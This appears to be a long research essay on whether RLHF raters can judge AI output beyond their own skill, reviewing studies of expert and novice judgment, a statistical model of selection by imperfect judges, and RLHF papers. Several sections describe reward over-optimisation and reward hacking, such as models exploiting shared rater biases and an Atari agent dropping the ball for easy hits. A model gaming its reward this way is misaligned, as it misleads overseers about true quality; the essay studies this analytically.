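The criticism applies to part of the training experiment. Someone who has solved almost no puzzles can hardly underestimate her score, so the bottom quarter's overconfidence at the start was partly inevitable. But students were randomly assigned to read the training packet or not, so it was equally inevitable in both groups. The difference between the groups afterwards must therefore come mainly from the training, as Kruger and Dunning pointed out.

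### Sorting physics problems by what they mention

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, studied what people who know little physics base their judgments on. Eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook problems into groups that could be solved in similar ways, without being allowed to work out the solutions.

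The undergraduates mostly sorted the problems by the objects in them. All eight grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on a sloping surface. The doctoral students sorted the problems by the law of physics needed to solve them. Six grouped two problems that looked different but could both be solved with conservation of energy.

Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average, and both closely reproduced their first arrangement when they sorted the problems again. The undergraduates were about as consistent as the doctoral students, so a developer who only checked whether raters repeat their own judgments could not have told the two groups apart. The doctoral students took longer on the first sort, 45 seconds per problem against the undergraduates' 30, perhaps because it takes time to work out which law applies.

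Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems, varying the objects and the governing law separately. Two were worded in terms of energy but solved by conservation of momentum, and an undergraduate labelled both "conservation of energy". In a separate test, they asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them decide how difficult a problem was. The graduate students nearly always chose words that the novices had also chosen. So the novices were looking at the right parts of the problem, but they didn't draw the conclusions that experts drew, such as that no outside force was acting.

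Sixteen people is a small sample, but Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, describes many follow-up studies, in physics and other fields, that use the same distinction. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre also compared experts with novices, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, and found that experts, too, were worse at deciding whether two mechanics problems had similar solutions when surface similarities interfered.

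The same habit would affect a rater, although judging answers is a different task from sorting problems. Suppose a one-kilogram lump of clay with 8 joules of kinetic energy hits an identical lump at rest and sticks to it, and a user asks an assistant how fast the two move afterwards. One answer, based on conservation of kinetic energy, is 2.8 metres per second. The other, based on conservation of momentum, is 2 metres per second. The second is right because part of the kinetic energy turns into heat when the lumps stick together.

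A rater who sorts problems as the undergraduates did would notice that the question mentions energy. The first answer is also about energy and its algebra is correct, so it seems to address the question, while the second seems to change the subject. If most raters choose the first answer for this reason, the reward model will learn another bias that raters share, and will give higher scores to answers that repeat the question's vocabulary.

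A novice could also choose correctly for a bad reason. If the right answer had used the word "energy" and the wrong one "momentum", the same rater would have chosen correctly. A developer who tested her only on problems where the wording suggests the correct law would overestimate how well she understands physics.

### Judging whether an argument is a proof

Checking a mathematical proof ought to be easier than writing one, because every step is on the page and the reader does not need to come up with the idea. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, tested eight American undergraduates studying mathematics or mathematics teaching, four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs. The students first tried to prove that if the square of a positive whole number is a multiple of 3, then so is the number. Two of them succeeded.

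Each student then read four arguments for the theorem by earlier students and decided whether each one proved it. Only one did, by showing that a number one or two more than a multiple of 3 has a square that is not a multiple of 3. Another contained many errors. In a third, the student wrote the square as n times n and stated without justification that n was a multiple of 3. The last proved the converse, a true but different theorem, which is that if a number is a multiple of 3, then so is its square.

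Eight students each judged four arguments, for a total of 32 judgments. On first reading, 15 were correct (about 47%), eight were wrong, and in nine the student was unsure. Selden and Selden compare this with chance, which is a little harsh, because the students would have been right about 61% of the time if they had tossed a coin in the nine uncertain cases. But a student who rejected all four arguments without reading them would have been right 75% of the time, since three of the four were invalid.

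The students did worst on the argument that proved the converse. At first, four of them called it a proof and only two saw that it was not. One said she liked it and could "see it better than the rest." Its steps were short and familiar, and she seems to have taken how easy they were to follow as a sign that they proved what they were supposed to.

They also spent a lot of time on errors that did not matter. In the argument with many mistakes, most students puzzled over a line of faulty algebra that had no bearing on the conclusion. One student spent 15 minutes on this argument and then accepted it, objecting only to a minor fault in its notation. When asked how they read proofs, the students described checking every step and making sure nothing was missing, so a developer who interviewed them as potential raters would probably have been impressed.

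The interviewer, who taught their course, asked each student questions about the arguments and explained conventions, but did not tell them which argument was a proof. The number of correct judgments rose from 15 to 18 after a first round of discussion, and to 23 when the students reread all four arguments together. At the end they had to decide one way or the other, and 26 of the 32 judgments (81%) were right. Some of this improvement may have come from forcing students to decide, and some from cues in the teacher's questions. But much of it seems to have come from students rethinking material they already understood.

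One student, KC, at first judged only one of four arguments correctly. She called the argument for the converse a proof, answered several questions about it, thought in silence for half a minute, and decided that it was not a proof. By the end she had judged all four correctly, although she had not managed to prove the theorem herself. She learned to judge better than she could write, but it took an hour with a teacher who kept her attention on the task. A rater who skims two proofs and clicks on one is more likely to judge as KC did at the start.

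The two students who had proved the theorem themselves were the only ones who recognised that one of the arguments proved the converse. But one of them also wrongly said that another argument proved the converse, as her own first attempt had done. The study covered only eight students from one course, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Weber (2008) cites research suggesting that mathematics teachers also have trouble telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

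### Comparing calculus answers in pairs

The most direct way to test raters' knowledge is to have people who know different amounts compare the same pairs of answers. Jones and Alcock (2013) did this in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, using answers to a first-year university calculus question. The question, reproduced in *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021), gave a function of two variables that follows different formulas in different parts of the plane. Students had to describe its limits, continuity and partial derivatives in words, symbols or diagrams. They had seen the question six days earlier and had 15 minutes to write a page.

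Three groups then compared the answers two at a time and chose the one that showed better conceptual understanding. The groups were 193 students from the course, 20 experts (mathematics lecturers and postgraduates), and nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. They gave no marks and used no list of criteria. A statistical model much like the one developers use for reward models turned each group's choices into a ranking.

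Jones and Alcock report that the students' judgments were highly reliable and valid. They measured reliability by randomly splitting the class in half and comparing the two halves' rankings, and validity partly by comparing the students' ranking with the experts'. Comparing answers in pairs may have helped. Jones and Wheadon (2015) also had students assess one another without criteria, and found that the results were acceptable when students compared pairs but poor when they judged answers one at a time.

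This result lends some support to the argument for training on comparisons, because all but the very best students must have seen some answers better than their own. But these students had studied the material and just taken the test, and their pooled judgments may hide large differences between individuals. Each ranking of the 168 answers drew on 1,217 comparisons, so the average answer appeared in about 14. As the ratings of drawings showed, a group can be much more reliable than any one of its members. A few good students could also have compensated for weaker ones.

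The students were much less impartial about their own work. In 29 comparisons, the software showed a student her own answer beside a classmate's, and every time the student preferred her own. Jones and Alcock left these comparisons out of the analysis. Vanity may explain some of this preference, but a student who judges answers by whether they agree with her beliefs would also prefer her own.

Jones and Alcock included the social scientists to test whether people could judge the answers by neatness and layout alone. They predicted that this group would agree poorly with the experts, because its members could not tell whether anything in an answer was true. But someone who knows no calculus might well agree with a mathematician more often than by chance.

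The advice students received before the test suggests some of them. It told students to think about whether their statements were correct and their explanations convincing, but also whether their writing was clear, their diagrams well labelled and their layout helpful to the reader. A social scientist can see many of the qualities in the second group. These qualities also tend to go with understanding in students' work, because a student who understands partial derivatives has more to say about them and can draw a graph, while one who does not may write only three lines.

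How well someone can judge by appearance depends on how closely appearance follows quality. Suppose a ranking by appearance alone correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.5. By the same formula as before, a social scientist who understood none of the mathematics and judged only by appearance would choose the same answer as the experts in about 67% of pairs, slightly better than Kruger and Dunning's low scorers did at grading grammar.

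Appearance is a weaker sign of understanding in an AI assistant's answers, because a recent model writes orderly paragraphs with headings and correct notation whether or not its reasoning is sound. If both answers in a pair look like the work of a good student, the social scientist has no basis for choosing between them, but the lecturer can still check the mathematics. A developer could therefore get good results from raters without subject knowledge early in training, when many answers are visibly poor, and later collect comparisons from the same people that contain almost no information about correctness.

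### How much a judge needs to know

These experiments partly support Kruger and Dunning's objection. Judging work depends heavily on knowledge of the subject, but it sometimes takes less knowledge than producing the work. The low scorers in grammar could still tell better tests from worse ones to some extent, and KC could eventually judge proofs of a theorem she could not prove. How much a rater needs to know depends mainly on how the two answers she is comparing differ.

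If one answer is obviously incomplete or confused, a rater may need to know almost nothing about the subject to choose the better one. If the answers look equally good but one contains a mistake, she needs to know enough to find it, or to follow someone who points it out. That can still be less than a writer needs, since a reader can see that a proof has established the converse without being able to think of a correct proof. But if the answers differ on a single fact or rule, such as which law governs a collision, a rater who does not know it is in much the same position as a writer who doesn't, and comparing the answers will not help her.

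Kruger and Dunning thought judging and doing go together in subjects such as grammar and logic, where knowing the rules is most of the skill. They did not extend this claim to basketball coaches who cannot dunk or appraisers of calligraphy who lack a steady hand. Much of what people ask an AI assistant for, such as explanations, calculations and advice, is closer to grammar than to calligraphy. Doing these tasks well depends mostly on knowledge, and a rater needs that same knowledge to judge the results.

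Before paying raters to compare answers, a developer could measure how well they can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Experts could write pairs in which the clearer, more polished answer is wrong and mix them with pairs in which it is right. A rater who relies on appearance would do well on the second kind and fail on the first, so her average over both kinds would be close to 50%. Ordinary pairs alone would hide the problem, because the better-looking answer is probably the better one in most of them.

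## A calculation of how far an imperfect judge can improve a writer

Most of the judges in these experiments were useful but imperfect. For example, low scorers grading grammar tests put about 60% of pairs in the right order. How much a developer gains from a judge this accurate depends on how many drafts the judge can choose from and what kind of mistakes she makes. A simple model lets us calculate both effects.

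Suppose the quality of one writer's haikus about paperclips follows a bell curve with an average of 0, measured in standard deviations. About two-thirds of the haikus then fall between −1 and 1, and about one in 44 is better than 2. A rater scores each haiku. Her scores also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r with quality, where r is 1 if she is never wrong and 0 if she is guessing.

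### From accuracy to better drafts

The formula that turned correlations into pairwise accuracy for the haiku ratings applies here too. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, adapted it from a measure designed for people who know no statistics. To derive it, take two haikus. Let x be the difference in their quality and y the difference in their scores, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Then

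$$y = r\,x + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e$$

where e is the rater's error, which varies as much as x and is unrelated to it. Plot x and e on the two axes of a graph, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The rater is right when x and y have the same sign. That happens in two opposite wedges of the graph, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin r. Dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives

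$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to an r of 0.31, 75% to 0.71 and 90% to 0.95.

In the simplest version of RLHF, the developer trains the model on the highest-scoring haiku in a batch. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove how good that haiku will be on average. Split the quality of each haiku into a part that the score reflects and a part z that it misses:

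$$\text{quality} = r \times \text{score} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;z$$

The rater picks the haiku with the highest score. Since z is unrelated to the scores, it averages zero in the haiku she picks, just as it does in the others. The expected quality of her choice from N haikus is therefore

$$r \times M_N$$

where M_N is the average value of the highest of N random draws from the bell curve. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral for it that a computer can evaluate. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

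| Rater's pairwise accuracy | r | Gain from best of 2 | Gain from best of 16 | Gain from best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Even the 60% rater is useful. When she chooses from 16 haikus, her choice is on average better than about 71% of what the writer produces. The 75% rater's choice is on average better than about 89%.

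Extra drafts can make up for poor judgment, but the number needed rises steeply as the judge becomes less accurate. A 75% rater needs about 100 haikus to match what a perfect judge gets from 16, and a 60% rater would need roughly a hundred million.

These figures assume a bell curve. When Reddy and Karmakar tested the formula on judges of computer code, it overestimated some judges and underestimated others. One automatic judge had a correlation of about 0.50 with the truth but achieved only 32% of a perfect judge's gain when choosing among 4,096 programs. Some AI models had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 74% when choosing among 32, because they were good at picking out the best programs even though their other scores were poor. In all the tests, though, better judges gained more from extra drafts.

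### Choosing among one's own drafts

The calculation is the same whoever wrote the haikus. A contractor could write all 16 herself, and if she is right 60% of the time about which of two is better, the one she picks will on average be 0.55 standard deviations better than her usual work. Nearly three in ten of her haikus are at least that good, so she has not judged above her own level. Gains of this size are what one would expect from Touvron and colleagues' argument about weeding out bad answers, and they don't require a generation–verification gap.

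Now suppose a 75% rater chooses the best of 16 haikus, the developer trains the model until its average haiku is that good, and they do this three times. If the rater stays as accurate as before, the average ends up about 3.75 standard deviations above where it began. If the model started out writing as well as she does, she would write a haiku that good about once in 11,000 attempts. By the third round she is comparing haikus of a kind she almost never writes, and the calculation assumes that she can still tell which is better.

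### Twenty-five raters and a bias they share

A developer can also improve accuracy by averaging the scores of several raters. If their errors are independent, averaging k of them raises the correlation with quality from r to

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k}}$$

Averaging the judgments of 25 raters who are each right 60% of the time raises the correlation with true quality from 0.31 to 0.85, and accuracy to about 82%. The haiku they chose from 16 would be 1.50 standard deviations better than average, compared with 0.55 for one rater's choice. Using more raters is therefore a fairly easy way to make up for poor individual judgment, provided they make different mistakes.

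Now suppose that all the raters like sentimental haikus, that sentimentality is unrelated to quality, and that it affects their scores as much as quality does. Each score is then the sum of quality, sentimentality and the rater's own random error. Averaging removes the random error and leaves the other two. With an unlimited number of raters, the average score's correlation with quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so accuracy cannot exceed 75%. If each rater alone is right 60% of the time, the average of 25 raters is right about 73% of the time, and adding a thousand more would raise that by only about two percentage points.

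Selection also makes the haikus more sentimental. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that selection divides its effect between quality and error in proportion to their variances:

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

The best-scoring haiku of 16 has a combined score of about 2.50. Because the two variances are equal here, that haiku is on average 1.25 better than usual and 1.25 more sentimental. The raters would like both changes, and no one could tell from their scores how much of the improvement was real.

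Agreement among raters can hint at how accurate they are. Two raters who are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors would choose the same haiku in only 52% of pairs. If they agree much more often than that, they are either more accurate than 60% or biased in the same way, and only an outside measure of quality can show which. The agreement that Leike reported among OpenAI's raters is ambiguous for the same reason.

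### Comparing haikus above the judging limit

The calculation so far assumes that the rater is equally accurate at every level of quality. Suppose instead that she has a judging limit. To be generous, assume that she is always right when at least one of two haikus is below the limit and guesses only when both are above it. In each round she picks the best of 16 haikus, and the developer trains the model until its average quality matches that of her choice, with the spread of quality unchanged. The table gives the model's average quality after each round, starting from 0, the average quality of the demonstrators' haikus.

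| Round | No limit | Limit 3 above the demonstrators' average | Limit at the demonstrators' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

With a limit of 3, progress is fast for two rounds and then slows sharply. The tenth round adds only about 0.07. The average does go somewhat past the limit, because the rater can still reject any haiku that falls below it. Once hardly any do, she has almost nothing left to reject. (The first column is absurd as a forecast, since no real model would keep producing such varied work.)

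In the last column, the rater cannot distinguish between haikus better than the demonstrators' average. The model still gains about two standard deviations, all of it by avoiding bad haikus. Raising the limit by 3 raises the result after ten rounds by 2.9. The gap that matters for training is therefore the distance from the demonstrators' level to the judging limit. Rejecting poor work adds roughly the same amount whatever that distance is.

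This kind of gap is different from high accuracy on ordinary work. One rater might judge contractors' haikus almost perfectly but see no difference among better ones. Another might be right only 60% of the time, whether the haikus are mediocre or excellent. A developer who tested both on contractors' haikus would hire the first, but after ten rounds the second would have improved the model more, and adding more raters like her would help even more. To find a judging limit, a developer has to test raters on pairs at least as good as those the model will later write.

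### When more training makes the answers worse

In all these calculations quality rises or levels off, but in real training it can also fall. If a developer trains a language model hard enough against a reward model, the answers may keep getting higher scores while becoming worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

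Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured it. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and recorded what the large one made of the results. True quality rose at first and later fell. When they chose the best of n answers, it followed

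$$\text{true quality} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a d of about 1.35, and the best of 60,000 about 3.2. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held up to n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different shape but also rose and then fell.

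Bell-curve errors cannot explain the fall, because under the variance rule a higher score always means higher quality on average, even if much of the increase is error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those comparisons, and the extra length does not improve them. Quality peaked higher with larger reward models and with reward models trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

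The experiment measured only how the small reward models departed from the large one. Gao and colleagues point out that it leaves out a second source of error, the difference between what raters choose and what people want. A developer training on human comparisons faces both sources of error.

Later work found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Reddy and Karmakar reproduced it in a tiny programming language where running a program shows whether it is right. Their judge scored programs only by length and by which instructions they contained. As the judge chose from more candidates, the programs it picked improved up to about 512 candidates, then got worse. With 2,048 candidates, its picks matched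 about 10% of the required outputs, compared with 83% for programs chosen by running them. In a second, much larger programming language, quality levelled off instead of falling.

Whether quality falls depends partly on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the common practice of penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. They proved that if very large errors are rare enough, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. If such errors are more common, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward and be no better than when it started, because the highest-scoring answers are mostly ones the reward model has scored far too high. Very large errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models they examined, but they warn that this may not be true of future sources of reward.

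More comparisons allow a developer to optimise harder before quality drops, though the returns diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a larger reward model, and recorded the highest true quality each one could reach. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only about 40% when the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but a straight line fitted badly. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, as one would hope with independent errors, but they did not test labels with a shared bias or labels from people.

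Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, as Meta did every week for Llama 2. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, the true score of a model trained against a fixed reward model fell by 90%. When they regularly updated the reward model with results from running a tenth of the programs, the final score was six times as high. Haikus can't be tested by running them, so the new information has to come from raters. New comparisons would correct errors in how the reward model predicts raters' choices, but they wouldn't help if the raters all like sentimental haikus or have reached the limit of their ability to judge.

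### A language model that judged its own stories

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) looked for a generation–verification gap in short fiction, with a language model as both writer and judge. They say a model has this gap if, for some number N, the story it picks from N of its own is better on average than a single story it writes. They tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge the stories independently. Both models picked stories that were better than their usual ones. The improvement grew as N increased, and it was greater for the larger model.

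By the calculation above, this definition is easy to meet. The gain from choosing the better of two drafts is 0.56 times r, so a model that is right 51% of the time about its own stories has a gap, and so does a contractor choosing among her own haikus. Meeting the definition does not show that a judge can recognise work beyond what she can write.

Motwani and colleagues also show that the gain from choosing between two drafts equals the average difference in quality between them multiplied by a measure of the judge's skill. The gain therefore vanishes if the model starts writing drafts that are all equally good, or if the judge can no longer tell better drafts from worse ones. It can become negative if the model learns to write worse stories that the judge prefers.

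They then trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 on its own comparisons. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot was coherent. Each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps, up to 13, and gave the newest criterion half the weight. They chose that pace because models trained on a single criterion kept improving on it, while their stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

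Three people with professional experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written each one, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Any two of them agreed on 77% to 85% of pairs, and they showed no significant preference for longer stories. These results are good evidence that a model can improve by comparing its own work, without human preference data. However, the researchers wrote the criteria, so the standard did not come entirely from the model.

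A model could reach a win rate of 70.5% without judgment above the original model's level. If the stories' quality follows a bell curve with the same spread before and after training, and the human judges made no mistakes, the average rose by about 0.76 standard deviations. More than one in five of the original model's stories would already have been at least as good as the new average. If the human judges were right only 75% of the time, the average rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, and about one in seven of the original stories would have matched it. On these estimates, training mostly made the model write more often at the level of its better stories.

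GPT-5.2 also compared the small model with a Qwen3 model that had twice as many parameters and had not had this training. Training raised the small model's share of wins from 12% to 40%, but it still lost more often than it won.

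## Summaries and web answers that raters preferred to human-written ones

The belief that training on comparisons can take a model past its human teachers rests mostly on experiments published between 2018 and 2022. In most of them, human raters preferred a model's work to work by other people. But this can happen without any rater judging work better than they could produce themselves, so what the results show depends a lot on who those other people were and how hard they tried.

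### Learning Atari games from a player and a judge

A video game's score measures the quality of play without relying on raters. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used game scores to compare imitation with preference feedback. An expert game tester recorded a few episodes of each of nine games, and the researchers trained a program to imitate the recordings. They then trained it further on comparisons between 1.7-second clips of its own play. They blacked out the score so that the program could not learn from it. With about 1,000 comparisons, the program outscored one trained by imitation alone in seven of the nine games.

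Combining demonstrations with comparisons usually worked better than using either alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where random play earns few points, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress, because judges cannot reward good play they never see. Demonstrations got the program to places in the game where some of its clips were worth choosing.

Outperforming a program that imitates a person is easier than outperforming the person. The researchers claim to have surpassed the game tester in only two games, *Pong* and *Enduro*, and the tester was poor at both, losing at *Pong* by an average of eight points. In *Q\*bert* the tester averaged about 89,000 points and the program about 14,000, even with 6,800 comparisons. A program that learned from the actual score reached only about 22,000, so poor judgment was not the main reason for the shortfall.

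Software, rather than people, made most of the comparisons. In the result with 1,000 comparisons, it always chose the clip that had scored more points, so it was never wrong. The researchers tried human raters only with 3,400 and 6,800 comparisons. The human comparisons worked better than the software's in one game, *Beamrider*, clearly worse in three, and about as well in most of the others.

The raters made random mistakes on 5 to 10% of pairs, but they also had their own ideas of good play. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying loses no points, and the program became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the program learned to drop the ball sometimes to get an easy hit when play restarted. Almost anyone can see what these raters were judging, but comparison with the game score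 still showed a difference between what they rewarded and what earned points.

### Comparing summaries of Reddit posts

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used posts from Reddit, an internet forum where people often end a long post with a short summary of it. These summaries served as demonstrations. The researchers kept about 123,000 posts, around two-thirds of them about relationships. They included only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that length would have less influence on the comparisons between summaries.

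Each rater first read two summaries of a post without seeing the post itself and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that a reader who knew the story might miss. The rater then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed those who performed worst. The released data contain 64,832 comparisons.

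On one set of pairs, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Raters agreed with each other on about 72% of the training pairs. When three raters judged the same pair, their majority choice matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater, which is the improvement one would expect from averaging out independent errors.

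In the final test, raters compared a model's summary with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when the model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on comparisons. When the model was ten times as large but trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, they preferred its summary 43% of the time, so training on comparisons improved the summaries more than the extra size did. With 6.7 billion parameters and training on comparisons, the figure rose to about 70%.

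Some of that advantage came from length. Within the limit, raters preferred longer summaries, and the models learned to write them. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which system had written each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then calculated how often each system would win if the lengths were equal. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate fell to about 65%. At that size, length accounted for about a third of the difference between models trained on comparisons and models trained by imitation.

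Stiennon and colleagues also saw over-optimisation with human judges, before Gao and colleagues measured it with an artificial judge. When Stiennon's team optimised a model too far for an early reward model's scores, raters liked its summaries less as the scores rose.

### How good were the human summaries?

The human-written summaries came from Reddit users summarizing their own posts without pay. Raters gave full marks for overall quality to 23% of these summaries, 45% of those by the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, and 20% of those by a model of the same size trained to imitate human summaries. The imitating model therefore roughly matched the quality of the human summaries, which was not high.

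Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to make small changes to existing summaries, some written by Reddit users and some by a model trained through imitation. Other raters preferred the edited version to the original about 84% of the time. When raters reject a summary they could have improved, they are not judging better than they can write. The experiment did not test whether the raters could write summaries as good as the final model's.

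Human references can be even easier to beat. In tests on news articles, the researchers used bullet-point highlights from the news sites as the human summaries. Raters gave these an average of 5.54 out of 7 and gave the article's first three sentences, copied unchanged, 6.23. Most of the difference came from length, but the copied sentences stayed slightly ahead after the researchers corrected for it. The researchers then read 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, probably because the journalist expected readers to have seen the headline, and in 10 the highlights contained information that was not in the article. The raters had good reasons for their preference, but scoring higher than the highlights doesn't show more skill than journalists have.

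A fairer baseline would have been a model trained on demonstrations that had taken as much effort as the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not afford to collect such demonstrations.

### Competing with one's own demonstrators

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing the argument directly. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web in a text-only browser and quoting its sources. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The training data included about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons from 56 contractors, most of whom had university degrees. The researchers then compared the model's answers to new questions with answers the demonstrators had written to the same questions.

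Raters preferred the model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. With the model's citations removed, they preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful because the model and the demonstrators followed similar instructions and wrote in a similar style, whereas many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers.

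Comparing two answers took about ten minutes, not much less than the 15 or so needed to write a demonstration, because a careful rater had to read both answers and check their claims against the sources. The researchers asked raters whether each claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge, not whether it was true. That made the task manageable, and two raters agreed 73% of the time. But as Nakano and colleagues point out, it also rewards a model for picking sources that raters will find convincing.

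The best version of the model was trained on the demonstrations and then wrote 64 answers to each question, from which a reward model trained on comparisons picked one. Raters preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. If preferences follow the formula that reward models use, this result and the best version's win rate against the demonstrators imply that the imitation model would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time. On that estimate, selection took the model from clearly worse than the demonstrators to slightly better.

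These results also allow a rough estimate of how much the imitation model would have improved if the contractors had spent their comparison time writing demonstrations, which Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test. The contractors spent about 1,550 hours on demonstrations and 3,600 on comparisons. In those 3,600 hours they could have written some 14,000 more demonstrations, more than tripling the total. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13 on the reward model's scale, where a one-point lead means winning 73% of the time. The extra demonstrations would therefore have added about 0.22 points.

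Choosing the best of 64 answers added about 0.75 points, but the model had to write all 64 for every question. A version trained with reinforcement learning, which wrote only one, gained about 0.32. So an hour of comparing improved answers more than an hour of demonstrating, though only slightly when the model wrote a single answer. The estimate extrapolates beyond the data, and a model trained by imitation would probably level off near the demonstrators' standard.

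### Professional writers and an assistant

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared replies from an assistant at Anthropic with replies by hired writers. Anthropic asked the writers, who had good reviews for earlier work, to write nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. For each conversation, the researchers removed the writer's last reply, had the model write 17 replies in its place, and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle. Raters preferred the model's reply to the writer's 56% of the time. They preferred the replies of a second model, trained only to be helpful, 51% of the time.

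Anthropic had not trained the model on these writers' work. It started from a model trained to imitate how it behaved when prompted with sample conversations, then trained it on comparisons, with no separate stage of imitating demonstrations. The result shows that a model can roughly match paid writers after learning from very few demonstrations, but it can't show that a model surpassed its demonstrators.

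Bai and colleagues urge caution because they thought many of the writers' questions, such as a general request to explain fracking, were easy for a model. They said they could probably have come up with many questions on which people would do better. The result also depends partly on which questions people ask, since raters liked the helpful-only model at least as much as the other model in ordinary conversations, but it did worse on the writers' questions.

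Some of the model's mistakes were also hard to notice. When a writer asked about the history of the word "gaol", the model's answer contained errors that the researchers thought most readers would miss unless they looked them up.

The researchers expected people who wrote well to judge well, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the argument for comparisons. They selected raters from samples of their writing and did not check the raters' choices. The raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. This doesn't prove that good writers judge badly, because Anthropic deliberately let the raters follow their own idea of what was helpful.

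### What else could explain the gains

A model can win more than half the time without writing better than people can. The table shows what share of the human texts would be at least as good as the model's average text. Like the calculation for Qwen3's stories, it assumes that the quality of human texts and the quality of model texts follow bell curves of equal spread.

| Model | Human competitor | Model's win rate | Human texts as good as the model's average, if raters are never wrong | The same, if raters are right 75% of the time |
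|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser, 1.3 billion parameters | Authors of the Reddit posts | 61% | 35% | 29% |
| Summariser, 6.7 billion parameters, adjusted for length | Authors of the Reddit posts | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| WebGPT | Its own demonstrators | 56% | 42% | 38% |
| WebGPT | Reddit users with the most votes | 69% | 24% | 16% |
| Anthropic's assistant | Hired writers | 56% | 42% | 38% |

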